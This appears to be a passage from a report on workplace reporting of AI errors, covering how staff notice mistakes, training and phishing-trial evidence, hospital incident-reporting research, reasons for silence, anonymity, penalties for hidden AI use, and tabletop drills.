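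People without technical training are fairly good at noticing an AI error when they have something independent to compare the output with, such as a patient, a source document or a claimant on the phone, but poor at it when they turned to the AI because they didn't know the answer. This difference seems to explain much of the evidence. An employer can help by keeping the source next to the output, for example by showing the recording of a consultation alongside the AI's note.

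Users can also find faults that experts didn't think to look for. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues asked 17 people without technical backgrounds to examine software that scores online comments for toxicity. Each person rated a few comments, and a tool then predicted how they would rate the rest and showed them where the software's scores were likely to differ from theirs. The participants found problems that formal audits had already identified and some that had received less attention. For instance, the software underrated veiled forms of hate and overrated slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed.

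These participants had a purpose-built tool and were looking for faults, unlike a recruiter doing routine work. The study is still a good reason not to leave the search to engineers alone. It also suggests a way to help the recruiter, who could not have seen the problem in any single rejection. A monthly summary of who reached interview would show them the pattern.

### The child protection report in Victoria

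One case involved several of these failures. In September 2024 the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator for the Australian state of Victoria, published its investigation into a child protection worker's use of ChatGPT. The worker had used it while drafting a Children's Court report about a young child whose parents had been charged with sexual offences. The report described a doll that the father had reportedly used for sexual purposes as a sign that the parents were providing suitable toys.

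The worker either didn't see this error or didn't correct it, and the report went to the court. The report contained other signs of ChatGPT, including awkward sentences and language that didn't match the department's training and guidelines. Recognising these signs required familiarity with child protection reports, but no knowledge of how a language model works. The department later reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit and found 100 with previously unnoticed signs that staff might have used ChatGPT.

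The department notified the commissioner in December 2023 because of a privacy incident in which the worker had put sensitive details about the family into a public tool. The reassuring sentence about the doll could have done the child more harm, though it didn't change the outcome.

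## How do staff learn of the duty and the channel, and does training work?

An employee who recognises an AI error still has to know that the organisation wants a report and where to send it. Employers explain this in courses, policy notices and intranet pages, often months before anything goes wrong. Trials in hospitals and computer security suggest that courses change knowledge more reliably than behaviour, and that a timely reminder or an easy-to-find form may work as well as a course. None of those trials concerned AI incidents, and the largest didn't count reports.

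### What the employee has to remember

| How staff learn of the channel | What they must remember when something goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Induction or yearly course | That AI errors are reportable, and where the form is |
| Policy notice or email | That the notice exists, and where to find it again |
| Poster or intranet page | Where they saw it, or what to search for |
| Named contact | Who the person is, and how to reach them |
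| Manager | Only to speak up, but the manager must remember the rest |
| Button or prompt inside the AI tool | That the error is worth a click |

A yearly course depends heavily on staff remembering it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) cites computer security research in which people's quiz scores fell back to their starting level within four or five months of training. If knowledge of a reporting channel faded as fast, and AI incidents happened evenly through the year, about seven in every 12 would come after the course's effect had gone. Policy notices have much the same weakness, because a signature shows that an employee received the notice but doesn't show that they could find it again when busy.

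A named contact suits a small school like Northfields, where everyone knows the headteacher. In a hospital, the contact may have changed jobs or may be asleep when a night nurse needs them. If staff rely on their managers instead, every manager has to know about the channel, and some will decide a problem isn't worth passing on.

Staff have the least to remember when they can report through a button inside the AI tool, but the button has to send the report to their employer. If a thumbs-down goes only to the developer, the nurse may wrongly believe they have told the hospital. People who see only the consequences of an error need another way to report it. For example, the pharmacist who questions the penicillin prescription may never open the note-writing tool.

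### Courses on safe use and courses on reporting

An employer can train all staff to use AI safely without teaching them to report incidents. Australia's rules for federal agencies allow this, since APS Academy's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* lists mandatory AI training and safety reporting as separate items. A course for the whole public service, such as its AI fundamentals module, could explain why reporting matters, but each agency would have to tell its own staff where to report.

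Courses in other fields differ in how much they cover reporting. At UC San Diego Health, the hospital system that Ho and colleagues studied, staff take a yearly online course of videos and quizzes that deals largely with recognising threats such as phishing (fraudulent emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password). At a large Swiss company described in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), employees who fell for a simulated phishing email saw a page that explained their mistake and told them always to report suspicious emails. The company had also added a reporting button to their email program two years earlier.

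The most practical example is a patient safety course for trainee doctors at a Dutch hospital. *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety* (Jansma, Wagner and colleagues, 2011) evaluates the course, which took one full day and two half-days over three months. Each doctor received ten pocket-sized reporting cards to fill in during ordinary work.

An employer could check whether anyone opens the reporting form during its AI course. If nobody does, staff may finish knowing that a channel exists without having seen it.

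### Surveys of what workers know

Recent surveys cover AI policies more than reporting channels. In the employment law firm Littler's annual survey of employers (2026), 68 per cent of respondents had a formal policy on AI at work, up from 38 per cent in 2025. EisnerAmper, a business advisory firm, surveyed US graduates in full-time desk jobs who had used AI for work in the past year, and 36 per cent said their employer had an AI policy (*Of Employees Who Use Artificial Intelligence at Work*, 2025).

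EisnerAmper's figure of 36 per cent is close to the 38 per cent Littler reported for the summer of 2025, when EisnerAmper ran its survey. The gap between 36 per cent and Littler's other figure of 68 per cent therefore doesn't show that staff are unaware of half of the policies. The surveys also differ in what they measure, since Littler counts employers and EisnerAmper counts workers, many of whom may share a large employer. Both firms sell advice to businesses, so they have some interest in the subject.

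Other surveys give more reason to doubt that staff know the rules:

- The polling company Gallup asked US workers in 2025 whether their employer had implemented AI to improve productivity, efficiency and quality. As HR Dive's *Employees Say They’re Fuzzy on Their Employers’ AI Strategy* (2025) reports, 23 per cent didn't know.
- In a 2026 survey by a trade publication, IT Brew's *More than one-third of IT pros aren’t confident employees know AI policies*, 35 per cent of IT staff had little or no confidence that colleagues who used AI knew the company's rules on AI use and data security. Only 12 per cent were very confident.

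Some of the quarter of workers in the Gallup result may have jobs that don't involve AI, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that a quarter of workers use AI without knowing the rules. By February 2026, half of US employees were using AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 41 per cent said their organisation had adopted it, according to a Gallup survey of 23,717 people (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). Some of the difference is probably due to people using tools that their employer never introduced, and such tools are unlikely to come with instructions on where to report an error.

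Executives may not notice if the message doesn't reach staff. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports a survey in which 90 per cent of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI, while three in ten employees said they didn't feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour. WRITER, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, surveyed 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees in the US and Europe between December 2025 and January 2026. All the employees used generative AI at work. The two results aren't direct opposites, because most employees didn't report feeling unsafe, but they suggest that an employer should ask staff, rather than executives, whether employees feel safe raising concerns.

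A better survey question might be, "If an AI tool gave you a harmful answer today, where would you report it?" The employer could then check each answer against the correct reporting channel. A yes-or-no question about whether staff know the rules will overstate how many do, because people can say yes without having to prove it.

### Knowing that a system exists

Hospital surveys have included more precise questions. *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans, Berry and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six South Australian hospitals and asked whether they knew that their hospital had an incident reporting system. Those who knew of it were also asked whether they knew how to get the form and what to do with it once completed. The system was at least five years old.

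| | Doctors | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the hospital had a reporting system | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Knew how to find the form | 43.0% | 88.3% |
| Knew what to do with a completed form | 49.7% | 81.9% |
| Had ever completed one | 64.6% | 89.2% |

Asking only the first question would have revealed almost no problem. Although 115 doctors had completed a form at some point, only 77 knew how to find one, so at least 38 had reported before but couldn't readily do so again.

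Agency nurses were less likely than permanent nurses to know where to find the reporting form (57.1 per cent compared with 89.1 per cent). The survey included only 14 agency nurses, so the lower figure probably represents eight people. It would still be sensible to give agency staff the reporting link on their first shift instead of waiting for the next yearly course.

Attending a course doesn't guarantee that someone can use the system either. Kurihara, Nagao and Tokuda (2021), in *Incident reporting among physicians‐in‐training in Japan*, surveyed 6,164 trainee doctors. Although 78 per cent had attended patient safety lectures, 40.6 per cent did not know how to submit an incident report. Even if that 40.6 per cent included everyone who had missed the lectures, nearly a quarter of those who attended still did not know how.

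Many hospital staff receive no training in reporting incidents. *Understanding Engagement With Incident Reporting Systems Among NHS Healthcare Professionals* (Mahajan, Parpia and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 73 staff at one English hospital. Of these, 68 were familiar with the reporting system, but only 12 had received training at induction and 29 had never had any. The researchers recruited partly through WhatsApp groups, so the respondents may not represent the hospital's staff, let alone the NHS's.

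### Searching for the link at Anthropic

In an online discussion, an Anthropic employee described a small test of the company's anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The account apparently dates from 2024, before Anthropic published the whistleblowing policy. The employee remembered that the line existed and guessed that it had a shortcut link, but couldn't recall whether the link's name used "reports", "violations" or something else. The employee found it by searching the links that began with "rsp-". Its name included the word "noncompliance", so the employee added a few other names that would also work.

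The link led to a two-page policy and, from there, to an outside reporting platform that staff could open from a personal device. The employee put the cursor in the text box but did not send anything.

This person knew the company's system of shortcuts and the abbreviation for its safety framework. A receptionist who knew neither might have given up. Still, the test took little effort and produced an immediate improvement, and any employer could repeat it. The employer might ask ten people in different jobs, including a contractor and someone on a night shift, to find where they would report a wrong answer from an AI tool. An observer would note the words they searched for and make searches for those words lead to the form.

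Testing ten people is enough to reveal an obstacle but not to measure how common it is. If eight of ten randomly chosen staff found the form, the share of all staff who would find it could plausibly be from about 49 to 94 per cent. People taking the test also know that there is a form to find, so the result can't show whether they would have thought to look for one.

There is little other evidence from AI companies. AIWI's earlier interviews suggested that many insiders didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system. With Coventry University, it has developed a survey for employees of six leading developers that covers awareness, barriers to speaking up and disclosure channels, and it plans to publish a report. To keep out impostors, the survey includes questions about details that AIWI thinks only insiders would know. If non-technical staff such as office managers can't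 answer them, the results may represent engineers better than other employees.

### What phishing trials found

Phishing training is the best-tested attempt to get ordinary staff to respond to a computer problem. Ho and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health for eight months in 2023, while the organisation sent them simulated phishing emails. Some employees who clicked a link immediately saw a lesson, a method called embedded training. A randomly chosen control group saw only an error page.

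Employees who received embedded training clicked on simulated phishing emails less often than the control group, by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Click rates varied far more by email, from 1.8 to 30.8 per cent. Few people took in the lesson. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff formally completed fewer than 24 per cent.

The yearly security course made no detectable difference. People who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. This part of the study wasn't randomised and had no untrained group. The result would have been the same if the course's benefit never faded, although the earlier research on fading makes that unlikely.

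All of this evidence is about whether employees click on phishing emails. An employee who doesn't click may have recognised the email, ignored it or never opened it, and none of these means that the security team received a report.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) also measured reporting in a Swiss study, *Phishing in Organizations*. They gave employees a reporting button and tracked more than 14,000 of them for 15 months. Embedded training made employees more likely to fall for phishing, but employees kept using the button throughout. Their reports exposed new phishing campaigns quickly, and the company could handle the extra work.

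The later trial, with 4,554 employees, tested the effect of reminders separately from that of lessons. Among people who fell for at least one of three simulated phishing emails, 7.9 per cent of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7 per cent of those who saw the training page and 1.5 per cent of those who got only a warning email. Lain and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from the reminder rather than the content. One employee explained, "I closed it as soon as I knew it was a phishing email test". But the warning email also threatened compulsory training and went to the employee's manager, so it was a fairly forceful reminder.

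The company promised some participants a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email, but they reported no more than the control group did. Only a few of the 25 people interviewed afterwards knew about the offer. Most participants had never received the offer, but the result also suggests that a single email is an unreliable way to announce something to staff.

### Trials that counted reports

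Hospital studies give more direct evidence on whether training works, because several counted incident reports before and after it. They covered patient safety in general, mostly among doctors.

Jansma and colleagues compared 44 trainee doctors who took the Dutch course with 32 at another hospital. After the course, 86 per cent felt they knew what to do if they were involved in an incident, up from 60 per cent. Reports in the hospital's system rose from 19 to 44, but the number of doctors who reported did not increase. The course seems to have led existing reporters to report more often without getting others to start. This matters for AI because many non-specialist staff have never reported an AI error.

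Thirty-six of the doctors filled in 165 pocket cards in the first part of the course, more than the number of voluntary reports, so they could clearly notice and describe incidents. The comparison is unfair because the cards were an assignment, but they suggest that recognising what to report was not the doctors' main difficulty.

Another course had less effect. *Do specialty registrars change their attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards reporting incidents* found that two days of training improved the attitudes and intentions of 33 doctors for at least six months, but their reporting did not change significantly. *The co-design, implementation and evaluation of a serious board game* found that after junior doctors played a training game, reporting changed at one hospital but not at the other.

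Larger increases tend to come from packages of measures. In *Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (2007), ten hospital units in South Australia received intensive teaching, new ways to report and better feedback, while ten others carried on as before. On inpatient wards, the package added about 60 reports per 10,000 occupied bed days (95 per cent confidence interval 24 to 97). The study can't separate the effect of the teaching from that of the other measures. Staff sent 1,005 reports on a one-page form and 264 through a call centre, so the simple form may account for much of the increase.

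Another hospital cut its form from 16 fields to seven and taught staff about it. *Speak Up For Safety* reports that use of the short form rose more than sevenfold in two years, from 0.96 to 7.38 per 1,000 patient-days. Total reports rose only 17 per cent, from a median of 188 a month to 220, so many of the short forms probably replaced long ones. An employer that launches an AI form should track both its use and total reports, as the hospital did, because a rise in the new forms may partly mean that fewer reports are arriving by other routes.

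Teaching alone may sometimes increase reporting a lot. In *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents*, monthly reports from trainee doctors rose from 0.6 to 5.8 after extra teaching, then to 12.3 after the hospital also involved its leaders and began giving feedback. The differences between the steps weren't statistically significant. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a review in which traditional teaching multiplied reports of drug reactions by 4.4 on average, but the confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 8.19, so the true effect could be a large rise or a fall.

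The research is too weak to support a confident estimate of how well training works. Cochrane's systematic review *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?* found only four studies that met its criteria. Two showed a significant increase in reporting, and the reviewers concluded that they couldn't advise hospitals what to do.

### What carries over to AI

As in medicine, some staff will probably know that an AI reporting channel exists but be unable to use it. If many doctors couldn't find the form in a system they had used before, a clerk probably won't remember an AI reporting address from a slide. Contractors are likely to need extra help in both settings.

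The phishing button is a less certain guide. A suspicious email is a single item with a button beside it, and the security team can usually tell whether it was dangerous. The false allergy note could have a button too, but the nurse must first realise that the note is wrong. The recruiter has no obvious moment to press a button, because each rejection looks normal. The same course could achieve less in an office than in a hospital, because most offices lack hospitals' long-established reporting systems and professional duties, or it could achieve more, because office staff start from almost nothing.

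Reminders seem worth trying because they cost little, but they would have to be frequent. Lain and colleagues cite research suggesting that the effect of a phishing exercise lasts 10 to 30 days. A monthly message could include a recent AI error from the employee's kind of work and a link to the form. The message to recruiters could include a question about whether any group of applicants has stopped appearing at interviews.

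Before paying for a longer course, an employer with a limited budget should probably put a reporting link in the AI tool and test whether staff can find it. A short course is still useful, especially at induction, because staff won't report a plausible but wrong answer if they think it is just something to correct.

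## Why do staff who notice a problem not report it?

A caseworker may know that a fraud score is wrong, open the reporting form, and then close it without submitting anything. Researchers have studied why employees don't report problems for more than two decades, mostly in hospitals and offices and rarely with AI in mind. The reasons employees gave probably apply to AI errors too. An additional reason with AI is that many employees use it without permission, so reporting an error can reveal their own unauthorised use.

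### What employees say about keeping quiet

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that whole workplaces often keep quiet about problems because employees come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. *Sounds of Silence*, their shorter version of the theory, describes how that belief can become stronger than the facts justify. If someone criticises a decision and later misses a promotion, colleagues may conclude that the criticism was the reason and pass the story on, even if the two were unrelated. Managers who hear no complaints may then assume that everyone agrees with them.

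Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin's *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003) reports interviews with 40 employees who were studying part-time for a business degree. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise a concern they thought important. The table gives five of their reasons, with invented examples of how each might apply to AI. Interviewees could give more than one reason.

| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 | Invented AI example |
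|---|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% | Everyone else seems to like the new tool |
| It could damage a working relationship | 27.5% | The manager chose the tool |
| It would change nothing | 25% | Head office has already signed the contract |
| They could lose their job or a promotion | 22.5% | A contractor's renewal is due next month |
| It could hurt someone else | 20% | A colleague approved the output without reading it |

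Among those interviewed, fear of losing a job or promotion ranked below three milder worries. A ban on retaliation may therefore reassure fewer people than its drafters hope, because it can't stop a manager from being a little colder towards a recruiter who criticised ranking software. About a third of interviewees also mentioned their own inexperience or junior position, and these concerns are likely to matter for staff who feel unqualified to question a computer.

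The sample was small and included many people in finance and consulting, who may be more confident than a ward clerk. The researchers also asked for examples of silence, so the study can't show what share of problems go unreported. But 26 of the 34 believed that colleagues knew about the same issue and were keeping quiet too. If that is typical, having several people notice an AI error helps less than one would expect.

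### Blame and no-blame rules

Psychological safety is a team's shared sense that members can admit a mistake or raise a problem without being humiliated. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes how the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson compared the errors detected in eight hospital units. She had expected units with better teamwork to make fewer medication errors, but they had more recorded errors. She attributed this to their staff being more willing to talk about errors.

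A nurse in one of the stricter units described being treated like a naughty toddler after making a mistake. Nurse managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error figures, observed the units and also found that openness depended heavily on the nurse manager. The study covered only eight units, too few to be conclusive, and didn't test what happens when a strict manager changes. But it suggests that a hospital-wide no-blame policy may have little effect on a ward whose manager ignores it.

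Fear of punishment persists in hospitals that have had reporting systems for years. Koskiniemi, Syyrilä and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, cite research in which more than 60 per cent of health professionals at a university hospital said reporting an incident could lead to disciplinary action. In their own Finnish survey, one respondent who had filed many reports recalled the unit manager asking what was wrong with them. A remark like that would discourage most people from filing another report, and a no-blame rule might not cover it because it isn't a formal penalty.

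*Nurse and Other Healthcare Managers' Experiences and Recommendations* (2025), by Koskiniemi, Jukarainen and colleagues, draws on interviews with 16 people who handle reports, nearly all of them managers. Some said they had to work hard to convince staff that nothing bad would follow a report, partly because of how previous managers had behaved. These Finnish studies describe people's experiences and don't test whether a no-blame rule increases reporting.

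AI makes blame harder to avoid because employers often require staff to check its output. If a nurse approves a note with a false allergy entry and finds the error a week later, reporting it also reveals that the nurse missed it, and the obvious response is to ask why the nurse didn't read the note properly. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists often went wrong when the AI did, so an employer that relies on human checking should expect people to miss some errors. Its no-blame rule should say explicitly that it covers errors the reporter approved.

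### The belief that nothing will happen

In the Finnish survey, 52 people wrote comments about shortcomings in how their organisations dealt with reports. Koskiniemi and colleagues counted 19 comments that reporting rarely led to any change, 12 about a lack of feedback, and only seven about blame or fear of consequences. The survey was about the software and didn't ask directly about any of these problems, so the counts can't show how common each one is.

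Staff who expected nothing to come of their reports may well have been right. Handlers told Koskiniemi and colleagues that some units left reports untouched for as long as two years, and that they themselves sometimes closed a report without acting on it because they had no time. One handler forwarded reports to senior management and had never received an answer. Telling staff that their reports matter won't help much if nobody acts on those reports.

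The usual remedy is to give feedback to the person who reported the problem. An automatic thank-you message did not satisfy the Finnish reporters, who wanted to know whether anyone had read the report and what had changed. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, recommends answering promptly and, where appropriate, explaining what costs and risks made another course of action impractical. This seems sensible for ordinary incident reports too, though the advice is not evidence that it works.

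The evidence that feedback increases reporting is encouraging but weak. Reports from the paediatric trainees rose after their hospital introduced feedback, but that wasn't the only change.

With AI, the employer often can't fix the fault itself and has to wait for the developer. It can still give the caseworker a useful answer that includes what to do in the meantime. For example, it could say, "The supplier has confirmed the problem with surnames but hasn't fixed it. Until it does, a person will check every high score for a claimant with two surnames."

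Morrison and Milliken recommend rewarding people who bring forward sensitive information. In the Swiss phishing trial, promising chocolates didn't increase reporting, which gives some reason to doubt that rewards work. An employer with a backlog of unread reports would probably do better to pay someone to answer them than to offer rewards.

### Lack of time and quick fixes

Many employees deal with a problem themselves and carry on working without reporting it. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) describes 194 failures recorded during a total of 239 hours observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. Of these, 166 were obstacles, such as missing supplies or information, and 28 were errors. For 93 per cent of the obstacles, the nurses did what they needed to continue caring for the patient and told nobody who could have prevented a recurrence. One nurse who ran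 out of clean linen took some from another unit, which may then have run short itself.

These nurses were conscientious. The researchers had mostly chosen hospitals known for excellent nursing, and nine out of ten nurses they observed for a full shift stayed late without pay, for an average of 45 minutes. Several said that solving problems alone was satisfying. Seventy per cent of the nurses interviewed also believed their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions on their own. One said, "My manager is not interested in hearing about things if they are small."

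Nurses also couldn't have reported every failure. At the observed rate, a nurse would meet six or seven in an eight-hour shift. If each report took ten minutes, reporting them all would take more than an hour, about twice the 33 minutes that nurses lost to dealing with the failures. A two-minute form would reduce the total to about 13 minutes. That is still a lot for someone who is already skipping breaks, so a short form works best with a rule that trivial corrections needn't be reported.

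Some evidence supports shorter forms, since total reports rose modestly at the hospital that cut its form to seven fields. But shorter forms shift some of the work to the people who handle the reports. Finnish handlers complained that incomplete reports took up their time because they had to look for information the reporter already had. A good compromise would be a two-minute form, followed by a phone call if the report looks serious.

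Managers can also take on some of the reporting. Tucker and Edmondson observed that managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were present on the unit. In an office, a manager could ask at the weekly meeting, "What did you have to correct in the AI's work this week?" and file any needed reports. This would help the accounts clerk who has quietly corrected the same supplier's details three times, but not someone whose problem is with the manager.

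The comparison with AI is imperfect because most of the nurses' problems were missing items, which gave them little reason to feel ashamed. People who quietly correct an AI error may be doing so to save time, but they may also be hiding that they used AI.

### When a report is a confession

Estimates of how many workers hide their AI use vary widely. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that nearly 80 per cent of 1,006 US office workers surveyed in spring 2026 were open about it with managers and colleagues. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports a Slingshot survey in which 45 per cent of employees hid it. Some of the difference may be due to how the questions were worded, since a person who is usually open may still have hidden it once.

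Fewer workers may be hiding their AI use. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey of 2,037 US workers by the software company WalkMe. The share who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7 per cent in 2025 to 32.5 per cent in 2026.

Only part of this silence about using AI comes from fear. Employees over 28 in the Slingshot survey tended to say they saw no need to mention AI, and such people might readily report an error. But in a survey covered by BetaNews' *Shadow AI?*, 30 per cent of workers hid their use because they feared they could lose their jobs. Smith (2026), in *Shadow AI*, reports that 42 per cent of employees in another survey felt they were cheating when they used AI at work. Several of these surveys come from companies that sell workplace software, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

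An experiment by Atlassian suggests that staff have some reason to worry about being judged for using AI. Atlassian asked 961 US office workers to judge the same email from an imaginary colleague, and told some of them that the colleague had used AI. Those told about the AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project. They also rated the colleague as much lazier, but this difference almost disappeared among participants whose own teams celebrated AI use. Atlassian didn't assign people to those teams at random, so the teams may have differed in other ways. Staff on a team that celebrates AI might also find it harder to say that the AI is wrong.

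Hidden AI use matters for incident reporting because some of the people who hide it also make mistakes with AI. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 57 per cent of employees who used AI at work had not disclosed some of that use, and 56 per cent had made mistakes because of AI. At least 13 per cent must have done both, though not necessarily on the same occasion. The survey covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, but the answers are now about two years old.

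Suppose a caseworker pastes a claimant's letter into a free chatbot and asks for a summary. The summary leaves out an illness, and the claimant loses a payment as a result. An honest report of this incident would reveal that the caseworker:

- used AI for the task
- used a tool that the office hadn't approved
- gave a claimant's medical details to an outside company
- didn't check the summary against the letter

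The caseworker could instead correct the file and say nothing, or report that they had misread the letter. Reporting a misreading might get the claimant's money back, but the office would record a human error and wouldn't learn that its staff were using a chatbot to summarise letters. In the Melbourne survey, 56 per cent of employees had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, so some people in this position may not be sure whether they have broken a rule.

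### Where to draw the line on penalties

An employer can promise not to punish people for reporting, as Defra does, and still discipline them for what the report reveals, so that promise gives the caseworker almost no protection. But a promise never to punish anything an employee reports would go too far, because someone could sell claimants' details and then avoid dismissal by reporting the sale.

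Some employers might prefer a middle course and give staff a lighter penalty if they come forward. Whether this works depends on how likely the employer is to find out anyway. Suppose the penalty for pasting claimants' details into a public chatbot is ten days' suspension without pay.

| Chance of discovery if the caseworker stays silent | Average cost of silence | Cost of reporting if the penalty is halved |
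|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 day | 5 days |
| 80% | 8 days | 5 days |

If the chance of discovery were 10 per cent, a caseworker who thought only about the penalty would stay silent unless the employer reduced the penalty for reporting to less than one day. At 80 per cent, halving the penalty would be enough. Real caseworkers also care about the claimant and their own conscience, so some would report in either case. But most employers can't see what staff type into a chatbot on their own phones, so a modest reduction in the penalty probably won't persuade many others.

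Leniency is unfair to colleagues who follow the rules, and it may encourage misuse. It weakens deterrence less than it seems to, however, because a ten-day suspension with a 10 per cent chance of discovery amounts to an average penalty of only one day. An employer that monitors AI use closely would lose more deterrence and could reasonably reduce the penalty instead of waiving it.

Strict rules may not prevent much misuse. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 67 per cent of employees whose organisation had banned generative AI used AI in ways that broke rules or put company information at risk, compared with 33 per cent where there was no policy. Many employees under a ban therefore have something to hide, and fewer would if they were given an approved tool that does the same job. The figures don't show that bans backfire, because employees without a policy have fewer rules to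 break, and some organisations may have introduced a ban because of earlier misuse.

For an employer that can't easily detect misuse, a workable line might look like this:

| What happened | What the employer does |
|---|---|
| An employee reports an honest mistake with an approved tool | No penalty |
| An employee reports their own use of an unapproved tool soon after noticing a problem | No penalty, but they must stop using it and help to limit the damage |
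| Someone else discovers the unapproved use first | The normal disciplinary rules apply |
| An employee intended harm, destroyed evidence or continued after a warning | The normal disciplinary rules apply, even if they report it |

The time limit should start when the employee notices the problem, because many AI errors go unnoticed for months. Someone other than the line manager should decide which row applies, and staff should be able to ask that person about a case without giving names. The employer also has to be honest with staff about what it can't promise, since it may have to tell a data protection regulator about the claimant's details, and a nurse's professional body can make its own decisions.

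The line will sometimes be hard to apply. An employee who used an unapproved chatbot every day for a year and then reported the first serious error would escape punishment, while a colleague caught using it once would not. That outcome is uncomfortable, but the employer learns about a year of exposed data that it would otherwise have missed.

### What anonymity costs

Anonymous reporting is the other common way to address fear of reporting. Morrison and Milliken recommend it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have anonymous lines. It should help most when employees worry about being labelled or damaging a relationship, but it doesn't help those who have no time to report or expect no result.

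Anonymous reporting also works only if staff believe it is anonymous. Koskiniemi and colleagues cite earlier research in which a fifth of the people who used incident-reporting software did not trust it to keep their reports anonymous. Two of the 40 people whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed asked not to be recorded, even though the study was confidential. Staff who use AI have some reason for distrust, because a workplace tool that requires a login can record who asked it what.

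The main drawback of anonymity is that it makes follow-up harder. Some Finnish handlers wanted access to reporters' details even when a report was anonymous, which would defeat the purpose, or at least a way to call them. A two-way system, in which the reporter uses a case number to read questions and reply, preserves anonymity but depends on the reporter logging in again. Short forms rely on someone being able to ask for missing details later, so an anonymous form may have to be longer than a named one.

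In a small team, leaving out the reporter's name may not hide who they are. If only one of five caseworkers handles claims from a particular district, any example from that district identifies the reporter. Whoever receives the report can pass on the fault without the example or, if the error is no longer hurting people, wait and combine it with similar reports from other teams.

For most AI errors, confidential reporting to a named person outside the team seems a better default, with an anonymous route for people who don't trust it. The recipient can call the reporter, give feedback and keep the reporter's name from the manager. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that lasting records linking failures to individuals may make people less candid, and that a fall in newly reported failures may then be mistaken for progress. The paper has no data on this, but the risk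 is a good reason to delete the reporter's name once nobody needs it to resolve the case.

Some incidents can't be fixed if the report is anonymous. If a chatbot leaves out a claimant's illness and the claimant loses a payment, the office can't restore it without knowing who the claimant is, and the claimant's file shows which caseworker handled the claimant's letter.

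## What can drills show about whether staff would report?

Someone who says in a survey that they would report an AI error may not report one when it happens. A drill gives staff an invented error to deal with, so the employer doesn't have to wait for a real one. In a tabletop exercise, a team talks through its response to an invented incident, and the employer learns what people say they would do. To learn what they actually do, the employer can send a simulated phishing email or put a deliberate, controlled mistake, called a seeded error, into normal work. Organisations already run tabletop exercises about AI, but most of the evidence on behaviour comes from computer security and airports.

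### An hour with an invented incident

The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), an Australian government guide, suits ordinary workplaces. Three to five people take part, including a facilitator who doesn't have to be senior. They can be staff, executives, board members or a mixture, and none of them needs technical knowledge. They read the centre's general advice on AI beforehand but see the scenario for the first time on the day. The guide offers three:

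- A chatbot called Sam starts giving customers misleading information.
- A recruitment tool raises concerns about fairness and discrimination.
- A grant application written with generative AI contains inaccurate claims and citations.

The facilitator introduces the scenario in ten minutes, and the group has a first discussion for another ten. For the next 30 minutes, the facilitator raises the pressure with injects, which are new pieces of information. In Sam's case, an inject could be a complaint from a customer who lost money. The group spends the last ten minutes agreeing on what to fix, and the guide suggests no more than three problems and three actions.

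The guide's best advice is to question vague answers. If someone says, "We would check the policy", the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. The same approach works for reporting. When a clerk says they would report Sam's mistakes, the facilitator can ask which form they would use, who reads it, and what happens when that person is on holiday. In an hour, five people can find out that none of them knows the answers, before a chatbot misleads a real customer.

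However, the briefing tells participants that something has gone wrong. The recruitment scenario resembles the case of the recruiter whose software ranks returning parents last, but that recruiter's main difficulty was noticing the pattern. A team could handle the scenario perfectly and still miss the same problem in its own software for months.

The exercise is also a weak test of whether staff are willing to report. The facilitator opens by promising a safe space and steers the discussion away from individual fault, which helps people speak but may make the meeting more forgiving than their usual workplace. A recruiter is unlikely to say "I'd keep quiet, because the head of HR chose this software" when the head of HR is in the room. An employer could run a separate session without managers, or have everyone write down what they would do before anyone speaks.

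The guide focuses on governance, such as who is accountable and what controls apply to a supplier's tool. It lets facilitators adapt the discussion, so an employer interested in reporting could add a question such as "Which of us would have seen this first, and what would they have done that afternoon?"

### Exercises for experts, directors and AI companies

Other AI exercises involve people whose roles are very different from those of front-desk staff. *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two that CISA, the US cyber security agency, ran in 2024 with AI companies, federal agencies and international participants. Participants explored how organisations should share information about security incidents involving AI. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft of CISA's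 playbook for working together on such incidents.

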